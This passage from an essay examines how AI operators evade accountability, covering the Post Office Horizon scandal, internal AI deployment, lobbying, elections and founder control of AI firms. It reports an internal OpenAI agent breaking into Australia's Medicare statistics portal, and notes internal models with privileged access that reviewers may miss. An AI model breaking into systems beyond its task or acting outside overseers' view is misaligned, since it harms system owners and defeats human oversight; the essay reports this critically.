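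The Post Office also had warnings that it didn't share. In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising it, concluded that a Fujitsu engineer who had testified for the prosecution had not told courts about bugs he knew of. Lawyers for convicted subpostmasters first saw this advice in 2020. In July 2016 the Post Office's chief executive, Paula Vennells, asked for a report on a blogger's claims about Horizon. A senior colleague ordered an urgent review and cancelled it the same day. That month the board approved a strategy that described the company's IT as not fit for purpose, and the Post Office's solicitors told the subpostmasters that human error or dishonesty was the most likely cause of their losses.

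### What the 2019 judgment found

Fraser found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls many times. The version in use until 2010 was "not remotely robust", and its successor was only slightly better. He accepted that the version running since 2017 was much more reliable.

He also found that Fujitsu staff could add, change or delete data in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge, and that a transaction they added could look like the subpostmaster's own. Fujitsu had concealed the extent of these powers until shortly before the trial, possibly from the Post Office too, which had made misleading public statements as a result. The facts came out because Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, testified for the subpostmasters. In September 2019, months after the hearings ended, Fujitsu produced about 5,000 more entries from its log of known errors.

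The Post Office could have asked for the audit record in every serious dispute, and Fraser did not accept Fujitsu's fees as an excuse for failing to, so it would be too generous to treat the Post Office as a customer deceived by its operator. By then, each admission of a fault threatened earlier convictions, which gave the Post Office its own reason to defend Fujitsu. A hospital network that has used a triage model for three years faces a milder version of this problem, because an audit might reveal that it has already harmed patients, who could then sue.

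The subpostmasters won, but most of their £58 million settlement went on legal fees. The Post Office spent £100 million of public money on the case, according to Computer Weekly's *Fujitsu UK pays staff bonuses as it sits on Post Office scandal*. Courts began overturning convictions in large numbers in 2021, and Parliament overturned most of the rest by statute in 2024. By 30 September 2026 the government had paid more than £1.7 billion to 14,000 people, as Lloyd reports in *Post Office scandal*. Fujitsu said in January 2024 that it was morally obliged to contribute, but more than two years later it had paid nothing.

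### Why Fujitsu kept the contract

The Post Office kept paying Fujitsu because it had no other system ready. According to the minutes of a January 2017 meeting of Post Office executives, Fujitsu saw the contract as a "cash cow" and the Post Office did "not hold the power" in negotiations. If Fujitsu wouldn't cooperate, the Post Office's only choice was to start building an alternative.

Eight years later the alternative was still not ready. Moore's *Why is Fujitsu still winning government contracts after the Post Office scandal?* reports that the Post Office agreed to pay up to £72 million to extend the agreement from April 2025 to March 2026. The Post Office told him that it had been trying to leave for years but couldn't switch Horizon off overnight. Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon software replacement contract* (2026) reports that in June 2026, more than six years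 after Fraser's judgment, the Post Office had still not signed part of the contract for a replacement. Exposing an operator's conduct therefore doesn't by itself end a customer's dependence on that operator.

The police have a similar difficulty, because the forces investigating crimes connected with the Post Office scandal share information over a network that Fujitsu runs. Computer Weekly's *Fujitsu police contract ‘complicates’ Post Office investigation* reports that the officer in charge said such matters "complicate" the investigation. Nobody has shown that Fujitsu interfered, but an operator under criminal investigation would not ordinarily help run the investigators' communications.

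### Where the comparison with AI fails

Horizon was ordinary accounting software, and its keystroke record could show who had reversed a payment. A complete log of a triage model would show that it ranked a patient ninth at 2 a.m., but not why. The model's developer may also not know about a fault, whereas Fujitsu's engineers had written down faults in Horizon. If the developer has since retired the version that made the decision, an investigator may be unable to run the case again.

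Other differences make AI easier to examine. Anyone can question a popular chatbot, and thousands of researchers do, so a company would struggle to deny a common fault for twenty years. Horizon's users saw only their own branches. A specialised model that a few hospitals use is more like Horizon in this respect.

The Horizon case differs from most AI deployments because few AI customers can prosecute the people who complain about the system, although a benefits office that uses AI to look for fraud comes close. The case is also weak evidence that operators plan to entrench themselves, because protecting a contract, a reputation and past convictions was reason enough to hide the faults.

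### Models that only their developers use

Subpostmasters could see and dispute Horizon's figures, but outsiders see nothing of a model that its developer uses only in its own work, a practice researchers call internal deployment. Such a model might write the company's software, run its experiments or help to train its successor. Stix and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect economic and strategic incentives to lead companies to keep more systems for internal use only. A model that speeds up research, for example, may be worth more to its developer as a private advantage than as a product. Stix and colleagues worry that a company could build up great power before anyone outside noticed. This is a forecast, and they acknowledge how little outsiders know about current practice.

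*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes how a developer may configure internal models differently from public ones, give the internal models privileged access to its systems and use them for higher-stakes work. An internal model might call on other models, change the code they depend on and start training runs that alter how later systems behave. A reviewer who reads only its answers, or inspects it once a year, could miss the combined effect of these actions.

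Most legal duties begin when a company releases a system to others. The European Union's AI Act covers systems that a company sells or puts into service, sometimes including for its own use, but it exempts research and testing before release. A developer could plausibly describe much of its internal work as research. California's law goes further, and since January 2026 has required large developers to send the state regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so a developer can leave smaller but still serious failures out of these summaries.

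### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

In one such failure, in June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of government emails and messages.

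| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 83 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
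| 23 November | The government releases the documents | 157 |

OpenAI seems to have been unaware of the incident for the first 54 days rather than hiding it. It found the incident while searching back through billions of test and training runs, which suggests that it wasn't watching this agent closely enough at the time. The next 29 days are harder to excuse. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents* reports that OpenAI said it spent them "validating and investigating the facts". The agency took only four days to confirm the flaw after seeing the email, and until then anyone else could have exploited it. OpenAI could have sent a short warning in August and the details later.

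It also sent the warning to an inbox for tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called both the delay and the manner of the notice unacceptable. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no sign that the agent had read patient records. The agency searched its own logs to check this, which it could do only because it ran the system the agent had entered. If the agent had done harm inside OpenAI's own network, the company would have held all the evidence.

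Australian officials then tried to control the news themselves. The agency's head of information security wrote on 18 September that he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything without mutual consent. Keeping quiet until engineers had secured the portal was sensible, but the detailed correspondence became public only in November, after Senator Fatima Payman asked for it.

### What secrecy can justify

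Operators have good reasons to keep many things from the public. If OpenAI had published the flaw in the portal before the agency repaired it, criminals could have used it. A hospital supplier's logs contain patients' medical details. Someone who stole a frontier model's parameters could remove the model's safeguards, and the theft would give a rival or a hostile government the product of an enormous investment.

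These reasons are much weaker against a cleared inspector, someone with legal authority to look, any security clearance the material requires, and a duty to keep it confidential. Hospital inspectors already read patient records under such a duty. The Houston case showed that an expert can examine a trade secret without making it public. An inspector can test a model on the developer's machines without taking a copy of its parameters. In *Reynolds*, the judges could have read the accident report in private before deciding whether the Air Force might withhold it.

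Some reasons for secrecy are valid. A company may keep its lawyers' advice confidential, because clients who feared inspection would stop asking for honest advice. Clarke's warning to the Post Office was advice of this kind. But legal privilege protects the advice, not the underlying facts, so it did not justify hiding the bugs. A supplier may also be unable to show one government's classified material to another government's inspector, even if the inspector is trustworthy.

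Every additional person with access is also someone a thief could bribe or hack. This is a reason to have few inspectors and to record what each of them opens, and it may justify keeping the parameters in the building, but it doesn't justify having no inspectors at all.

A harder objection is that the government employing the inspector may abuse what the inspector learns. It could pass trade secrets to a company it favours, or search the records of one that has criticised it. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic gives American developers some reason to fear this. The danger is smaller if the inspector is independent of the ministers who buy AI systems and is allowed to use the evidence only for the inspection.

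In the hospital case, hardly any of these exceptions would apply. To find out why older patients with chest pain rank too low, an inspector would start with the rankings, the patients' eventual diagnoses, the supplier's test results by age, its list of known faults and the date of each update. The supplier could hand over all of this without revealing the model's parameters, and the inspector could run any further tests on the supplier's machines.

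## How operators influence the rules that bind them

An inspector can see the hospital supplier's test results only if a law or contract allows it, so the supplier has a stake in the law. It might tell a health committee that audits cost too much, pay for advertisements, or support a candidate who opposes regulation. Unions, charities and other companies do the same, and legislators often learn from them how a rule would work in practice.

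Such advocacy becomes entrenchment when a victory makes it harder for opponents to win the next contest. If the supplier persuades one state to reject an audit law, its opponents can propose the law again next year. If it persuades Congress to bar all fifty states from passing one, they must first get a repeal through both houses and past the president. Even a cheap campaign, such as a letter to the right committee, could lead to a ban like this, so a campaign's cost doesn't determine whether it entrenches the supplier.

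### Stigler's theory of regulation

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. His article became the standard reference for regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it is meant to supervise. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article.

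The argument depends on how gains and losses are spread. Suppose a lax rule saves five companies $100 million each and costs 50 million patients $20 each. The patients lose $1 billion, twice what the companies gain. But no patient will spend a week fighting over $20, while each company can profitably spend millions. ProMarket (2021) lists lobbying, campaign money and jobs for people leaving politics among the things an organised industry can pay for.

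Stigler's theory predicts that companies will sometimes ask for regulation, especially when it keeps competitors out. His claim was too sweeping, as a later ProMarket essay argues. Many industries have fought rules for years and lost, so regulatory capture has to be established case by case.

### Why stricter rules can bring more spending

In *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2008) offer an explanation of why political reforms sometimes change little. They distinguish formal power, which comes from rules such as the right to vote, from informal power, which comes from money, organisation or force. Former slaves in the American South gained the vote after the Civil War, but landowners kept a plantation economy with low wages by using intimidation, violence and measures that took the vote away again.

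In the model, a small elite and a much larger public compete in each period, and the stronger side sets the rules. The elite's power depends on how much its members spend. Members of the public spend nothing, because each has too little to gain. Their power varies with how well they happen to organise, and a democratic reform adds a fixed amount to it.

Suppose five AI companies would each gain $50 million from a lax rule, and every $1 million they spend buys two points of power. Each spends $3 million, which gives them 30 points together and a 60% chance of getting the rule. Another $1 million would raise that chance by about two percentage points, which is worth about $1 million to the company that spends it, so none of them spends more.

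Suppose a reform then gives the public 20 extra points. If the companies kept spending $3 million each, their lead would shrink to 10 points and their chance of winning to 35%. But another $1 million would raise that chance by about three percentage points, which is worth $1.5 million, so they increase their spending until each is spending $5 million. That buys 50 points, which leaves a lead of 30 after subtracting the public's 20, and their chance of winning returns to 60%. The reform has cost the companies $10 million in total without changing the likely policy.

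In general, each member of the elite spends η/(φM) more, where η is the public's new advantage, φ is the power a unit of money buys, and M is the number of members. Here that is 20/(2 × 5), or $2 million.

The full offset requires that money works as well after the reform as before. If the reform also limited donations, each dollar would buy less power, and the companies would recover only part of what they lost. If the public's advantage is large enough, a small amount of spending gives the elite no chance of winning, and the elite may stop spending altogether. But Acemoglu and Robinson show that high spending can continue if members of the elite expect each other to keep it up. They also find that the public does better when the elite has less to gain. Making it easier for customers to leave could therefore weaken an operator politically, because a favourable rule would be worth less to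 it.

The model gives every member of the elite the same interests. AI companies disagree about regulation, and some of them pay for opposite sides.

### Users as political allies

A company may not need to spend anything to influence the rules if politicians fear its users. In *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, Culpepper and Thelen (2020) call this platform power. They argue that services such as Amazon and Google are so much a part of daily life that politicians avoid rules that might disrupt them, for fear of angry voters rather than of lost jobs or investment.

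Companies can also ask their users to help them influence regulation. Good Authority's *Uber wants to limit its drivers' rights in California* describes how Uber drew on its passengers' loyalty in a dispute over drivers' employment rights, and how Google used its own services to campaign against an Australian law on payment for news. Californians approved Uber's ballot measure in 2020, after Uber and its allies spent about $200 million. Australia passed an amended version of its law in 2021, even though Google had threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country.

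Dependence doesn't always create this alliance. Culpepper and Thelen point out that people who rely on an electricity monopoly want the state to restrain it because they fear high prices. The hospital network would probably welcome an audit law for similar reasons. A free chatbot is more like Amazon, since its users could see a regulator as a threat to their access.

The alliance breaks when people start thinking as citizens instead of consumers, as happened to Facebook over privacy and elections. AI seems to have reached that point in the United States. In an NBC exit poll in November 2026, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, although many of them presumably use it. But they may still be unwilling to lose their own chatbots, and no American regulator has yet tested this by suspending a very popular one for long.

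### Lobbying in Washington

Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI each spent a record amount on federal lobbying between July and September 2026. According to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), their filings show $2.15 million, $2.11 million and $1.53 million respectively, a total of $5.79 million. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put the total at about $7.5 million and found that the companies' combined spending had risen 61% in a year. Infobae attributes the gap between the two totals to different accounting methods.

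These are ordinary sums for large technology companies. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026) reports that Microsoft has spent at least $2 million every quarter since 2021 and that Google regularly spends more than $3 million.

Based on Acemoglu and Robinson's model, we would expect lobbying to increase after the government acted against the industry, and the timing fits. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) lists rules for releasing new models among the main subjects of lobbying, after the government halted Anthropic's Fable model in June. But Nvidia's market value also grew about fivefold in under three years, and growing companies tend to lobby more even when they aren't threatened.

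The filings show how much companies spent on lobbying and on which subjects, but not what the lobbying achieved. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) cautions that listing a bill doesn't establish whether a company supports every provision in it. OpenAI, for example, lobbied for antitrust protection for competitors that share information, which could help companies warn each other about dangerous faults or coordinate against newcomers.

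### The November 2026 elections

The industry spent far more on elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It launched in August 2025, a month after the Senate rejected a ban on state AI laws. According to *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025), by late 2025 it had more than $100 million from donors including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. An affiliated group announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a federal law that would override state laws.

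Leading the Future's main opponent, Public First, also received industry money. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Anthropic gave half of the $80 million raised by Public First's political arm. The table uses figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published before two of Leading the Future's races were decided.

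| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter oversight |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Alex Bores's primary in New York | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future won more often partly because it supported many candidates in safe seats. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that the group concentrated on primaries, where it thought money would do more to make candidates known and shape their views on AI.

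Leading the Future's best-known success was the defeat of Bores, who had sponsored New York's AI safety law. Bores blamed AI "oligarchs", but Public First spent almost twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future spent opposing him, so money alone can't explain the result.

Other large campaign spending failed outright. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Republican Senator Darline Graham, who lost in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points. In Florida, the group spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship and then supported state AI regulation. Brockman also dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected.

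The money could still have an effect that election results don't show. In Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project says the group wanted to intimidate legislators out of proposing AI rules. If she is right, the evidence would be bills that legislators never introduced. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told reporters that legislators now fear voters more than industry spending.

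Voters often didn't learn what the donors wanted. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) describes an early advertisement for Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, that called him a "Trump conservative" and mentioned technology investment but not AI. Such advertising is common in American politics and doesn't entrench anyone, because the same voters can remove the winner at the next election.

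### Attempts to override state law

California, New York and other states have passed AI laws while Congress has not, and a federal law can override, or "preempt", state laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The Senate rejected the ban by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) describes a second Republican attempt that November, which also produced no law.

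President Trump then tried to block state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money. The order met opposition from both parties, and Republican governor Ron DeSantis of Florida was among those who said a president couldn't block state laws this way (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). By May 2026 several of the order's steps had stalled, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

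Colorado is the clearest case of a state retreating from AI regulation. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over its AI law. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement that relies mainly on public notices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but Polis had already expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it in 2024.

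Opponents of regulation have an advantage in Congress because a bill can fail in either house, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. NDTV Profit notes that this makes stopping a law much easier than passing one. There is still no general federal AI law, which suits companies that want no rules. But the same obstacles have kept the industry from getting a federal ban on state AI laws, despite more than a year of effort.

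A federal override of state AI laws could entrench operators more than anything else they have asked for, depending on its wording. In June 2026 two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. The freeze would then have ended unless Congress renewed it, so opponents would have needed only to prevent a renewal (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026)). Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar new state duties in three areas. In November Trahan proposed changing this to "floor preemption", under which states could keep laws that protect people more than the federal one. A permanent override without such a floor would leave Congress as the only body able to strengthen the rules.

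### Staff and expert advice

In Stigler's theory, a later job is one of the rewards an industry can offer, and people move between AI companies and governments. Sriram Krishnan left Andreessen Horowitz to become a White House adviser on AI. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, which had tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI, joined Anthropic in 2025. Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft. George Osborne, who had warned American officials about prosecuting HSBC, joined OpenAI.

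These cases don't show how common such moves are, and there is no public evidence that any of these people did a company a favour in return for a job. Governments also need staff who have built the technology. Comparing the decisions officials made before they left to join AI companies with those of colleagues who didn't join one would provide better evidence.

Legislators also rely on the industry to explain AI to them. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* examined six Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024 and found that the 21 witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. The paper argues that these witnesses shaped which kinds of regulation senators considered practical. However, some people with industry experience were critics, including former insiders who warned about their old employers at the last hearing.

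The paper also cites the legal scholar Ari Waldman, who studied more than fifteen Senate hearings on privacy held between 2015 and 2020. At each one, technology executives presented privacy as users' control over their data. The Federal Trade Commission's reports and guidance often adopted the industry's practices. A regulator can therefore come to see a problem as the companies do, even if nobody offers its staff money or jobs.

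The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests frontier models, works with developers under voluntary agreements. Because it needs a company's permission to test that company's next model, it has some reason not to offend the company. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have established the office in law and given it $300 million over three years.

### Whether companies ask for rules to shut out rivals

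A rule can hurt small companies even if it treats everyone alike. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 0.01% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and 25% for one that earns $20 million. The economist Sam Peltzman, a more moderate follower of Stigler, accepts that a rule can improve safety and still have this effect. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two of his examples: US testing requirements for new drugs, and the 2010 bank rules, which led many smaller banks to close or sell.

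Critics suspect large AI companies of wanting the same. This is plausible when a company supports duties that would apply to everyone, but it doesn't fit California's SB 53 well. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reports that Anthropic backed this law in 2025, even though the law's duties apply to Anthropic and largely spare smaller developers.

The exemption doesn't completely clear Anthropic of suspicion of self-interest, because its main rivals are other large companies. A law requiring practices that Anthropic already follows costs it little and costs a less careful competitor more. This could benefit the public, since the competitor should have to improve. But a company's support for a law is stronger evidence of good faith when the law would force the company to change its conduct.

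Three facts about a proposal help distinguish these explanations: who pays, whether it exempts small firms, and what it would stop the company itself from doing.

| Proposal | Who bears the cost | Small firms | New limits on the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Large developers | Largely exempt | Must publish safety policies and report incidents within 15 days |
| Override of state laws with no federal duties | People who lose state protections | Freed from state rules too | None |
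| Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026 | Frontier developers | Mostly outside it | Tests and outside evaluation; a court can block a model |
| An industry-wide slowdown | Frontier developers and their customers | Could stop challengers from catching up | Slower development, if the rules bind the leaders |

The call for a slowdown is the hardest to interpret. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei urged AI companies to slow down. According to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, he feared that AI agents acting together could seize "the entire internet", and that they might do so in as little as six months to a year. A company that wanted only to sell more would be unlikely to describe its product this way. But a pause that kept every developer at its current level would also protect whoever was ahead. The call would be more convincing as a limit on Anthropic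 if the rules restricted the most advanced models first and let other developers catch up.

Industry leaders disagree even about mild regulation. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a body modelled on FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the idea, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator was a mistake. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) points out that FINRA enforces laws passed by Congress and that a government agency supervises it. Without such laws and supervision, an AI version would come close to what Stigler described, because the industry would write and enforce its own rules.

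### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic had opposed the ten-year ban on state laws. In 2025 Amodei called it "far too blunt an instrument", according to Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push to stop states*. In June 2026 the company wrote that states should keep full authority to legislate unless there was a strong federal law. Four months later Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress, and the company confirmed it, AFP reported.

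The draft bill that Anthropic pitched would require frontier developers to test their models, publish the findings and submit to independent evaluation. But the government could block a model only with a federal judge's approval, and only if the model posed an imminent danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. No other federal agency could halt a model on its own. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

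thezvi's blog post *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* concludes that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than a government unable to enforce rules on anyone. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly because it gave the government less power to make rules or shut a model down in an emergency. He added that these powers are also the easiest for a president to abuse against a company he dislikes.

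Anthropic had good reason for that fear. The Pentagon had blacklisted it, and in June the Commerce Department had used export controls to make it suspend its newest models for almost three weeks. The draft would probably have required a judge to approve an order like the one in June, and that requirement is a reasonable protection against retaliation. The high threshold is harder to defend, since it would prevent the government from stopping a model likely to kill 40 people.

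Distrust of the president also can't explain the override of state laws, because presidents don't control those laws. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, gave another reason in a reply quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He wrote that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that doesn't also restrain regulation, and he promised to revise the override so that states kept an important role. From January 2027 Democrats will control the House, where the leading bill is already moving towards protecting stronger state laws. If Anthropic still asks for the original override then, Cimino's explanation will be harder to believe.

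## How founders and executives secure control of the company

A company's owners could stop its leaders from refusing audits or lobbying against inspection laws, because owners can usually replace them. In a typical American company, shareholders elect the board of directors every year, with one vote per share, and the board appoints and dismisses the chief executive. If the hospital supplier's chief executive kept refusing audits and investors feared lawsuits, they could elect directors who would replace him. Most investors care mainly about returns, so they are likely to correct only conduct that costs them money. But founders and executives can weaken even this check in several ways.

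### Shares with extra votes

A founder can keep shares that carry more votes than the ones the public buys. Suppose the founder owns 15 of a company's 100 shares, with ten votes each, and everyone else owns the other 85, with one vote each. The founder then has 150 of the 235 votes, or about 64%, and wins an ordinary vote even if every other shareholder opposes him. He could sell five of his shares, which would normally lose their extra votes, and still have about 53%. In general, a founder whose shares carry k votes each needs more than 1/(k + 1) of all the shares for a majority, or about 9.1% with ten votes per share.

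The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel made the best-known case against letting founders keep extra votes per share forever in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017). The best person to run a company when it lists may not be the best twenty years later, and a founder has little reason to give up control when it starts to do harm. Suppose equal votes would make the company worth $20 billion more. A founder with 15% of the shares would gain $3 billion, so if control is worth $4 billion to him, he keeps it. If he sells shares until he has 10%, he would gain only $2 billion from equal votes, so he has even more reason to keep control. Bebchuk and Kastiel propose that unequal votes should expire after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless the outside shareholders vote to extend them.

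Google's founders gave the usual defence of founder control in a letter to investors before the company listed in 2004. They argued that outside shareholders press for quick profits, and that founders with secure control can fund projects that take years to succeed. Investors also know the terms when they buy, and can pay less for shares with less voting power.

Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found that investors at first value companies with unequal votes more highly than similar companies with equal votes, but that this premium fades in the years after listing. This supports a time limit on unequal votes better than it supports a ban. A lower share price compensates only investors, not the patients or other outsiders whom a founder's decisions may harm.

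### Staggered boards and limits on lawsuits

A staggered board protects directors by putting only about a third of them up for election each year. Opponents who win every contested seat still need two annual elections to gain a majority. In Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, shareholders can ordinarily remove such directors early only for misconduct or a similar cause. Some founders have arranged for this protection to take effect only under certain conditions. Meta's charter would stagger its board if the shares with extra votes lost their majority. Anthropic's board will divide into three groups with three-year terms once most of the founders have left and their special share has ended, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

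Shareholders who can't outvote a founder may still be able to sue. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg planned to issue non-voting Facebook shares so he could give away most of his wealth and keep control. His own votes carried the proposal, but shareholders sued in Delaware, and the company dropped the plan in 2017, days before he was due to testify.

A company can make such shareholder lawsuits much harder by incorporating in another state. In January 2024, a Tesla investor with only nine shares persuaded a Delaware judge to cancel Elon Musk's 2018 pay package. The state's supreme court restored the package in December 2025. By then Tesla and Musk's SpaceX had both reincorporated in Texas, which lets companies require shareholders to own a minimum stake before they can sue directors on the company's behalf.

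SpaceX set the minimum at 3% of its shares, worth roughly $53 billion at its listing value of about $1.77 trillion. It also requires investors to take disputes to private arbitration and bars them from suing as a group. Mint's *How SpaceX's IPO cements Elon Musk's grip on the company* quotes the law professor Ann Lipton, who said the company was "closing off every possible avenue" for shareholder influence. However, the limits may not survive. In Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily*, lawyers said that investors would certainly challenge the limits in court, and that SpaceX could face an impractical number of separate arbitrations.

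### Control of four AI developers

Meta, SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic all have boards that can dismiss the chief executive. They differ in who chooses the directors.

| Company | Who appoints and removes directors | What changed as it sought public investors |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Shareholders, but Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes | It created ten-vote shares in 2009, three years before listing |
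| SpaceX, including xAI | Shareholders, but Musk has about 85% of the votes | It restricted lawsuits and required arbitration |
| OpenAI | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation | It removed the limits on investors' profits in 2025; it has not listed yet |
| Anthropic | A trust for four of the seven seats; the founders can decide the other three | It gave the founders a share with 50.1% of general votes |

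Zuckerberg's position closely resembles the worked example, since he owns about 13% of Meta's shares. Outside investors have repeatedly supported proposals to give every share an equal vote, and he has used his own votes to defeat those proposals each time.

Musk has even more control. According to SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), holders of the ten-vote shares elect a majority of the board by themselves, and Mint reports that Musk holds around 94% of those shares. National Law Review's *SpaceX IPO Governance* (2026) notes that the extra votes have no expiry date. Bebchuk and Kastiel wrote in June that even investors who admire Musk should worry about a structure that frees him from all constraint. Musk seemed to share this concern about Tesla in July 2025, when he said he wanted "not so much control that I can't be thrown out if I go crazy".

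Musk's control of SpaceX matters to people who own no shares, because the company operates both Starlink and the Grok models. It also lets him move money between his businesses. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and CNA's *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO* reports that Starlink's profits help cover xAI's losses.

OpenAI began as a non-profit and later created a business that capped its investors' profits. In December 2024 it proposed a restructuring that would have ended the non-profit's control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities. Under the restructuring of October 2025, investors hold ordinary shares with no profit cap. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time.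 The Foundation's safety committee can also halt the release of a model.

This gives the Foundation complete legal control. But nearly all its directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure began, so they were largely supervising themselves. The terms could also be loosened. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify their agreement to make a stock market listing easier.

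OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026. Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion* reports that the company was also discussing a government stake, which would give officials the same reason to spare it as a loan guarantee would. In September, Altman said that OpenAI would not list in 2026 because of concerns about AI safety, according to *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026), which forecasts a listing by early 2027.

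### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this legal form lets directors consider the public but doesn't make them answer to it. In 2023 Anthropic therefore gave a special share to a trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. The share lets the trustees elect directors, and the number they could elect was to grow over time (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023).

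The trust now has the right to fill four of the seven seats, but it was slow to fill them all. In *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), loops reports that one of the four was vacant on 7 October, and that the chief executive could break a tied vote. A vote to dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have been tied if the trust's three directors had supported it and the other three, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, had opposed it. Amodei could then have broken the tie to keep his job, unless a rule on conflicts of interest stopped him.

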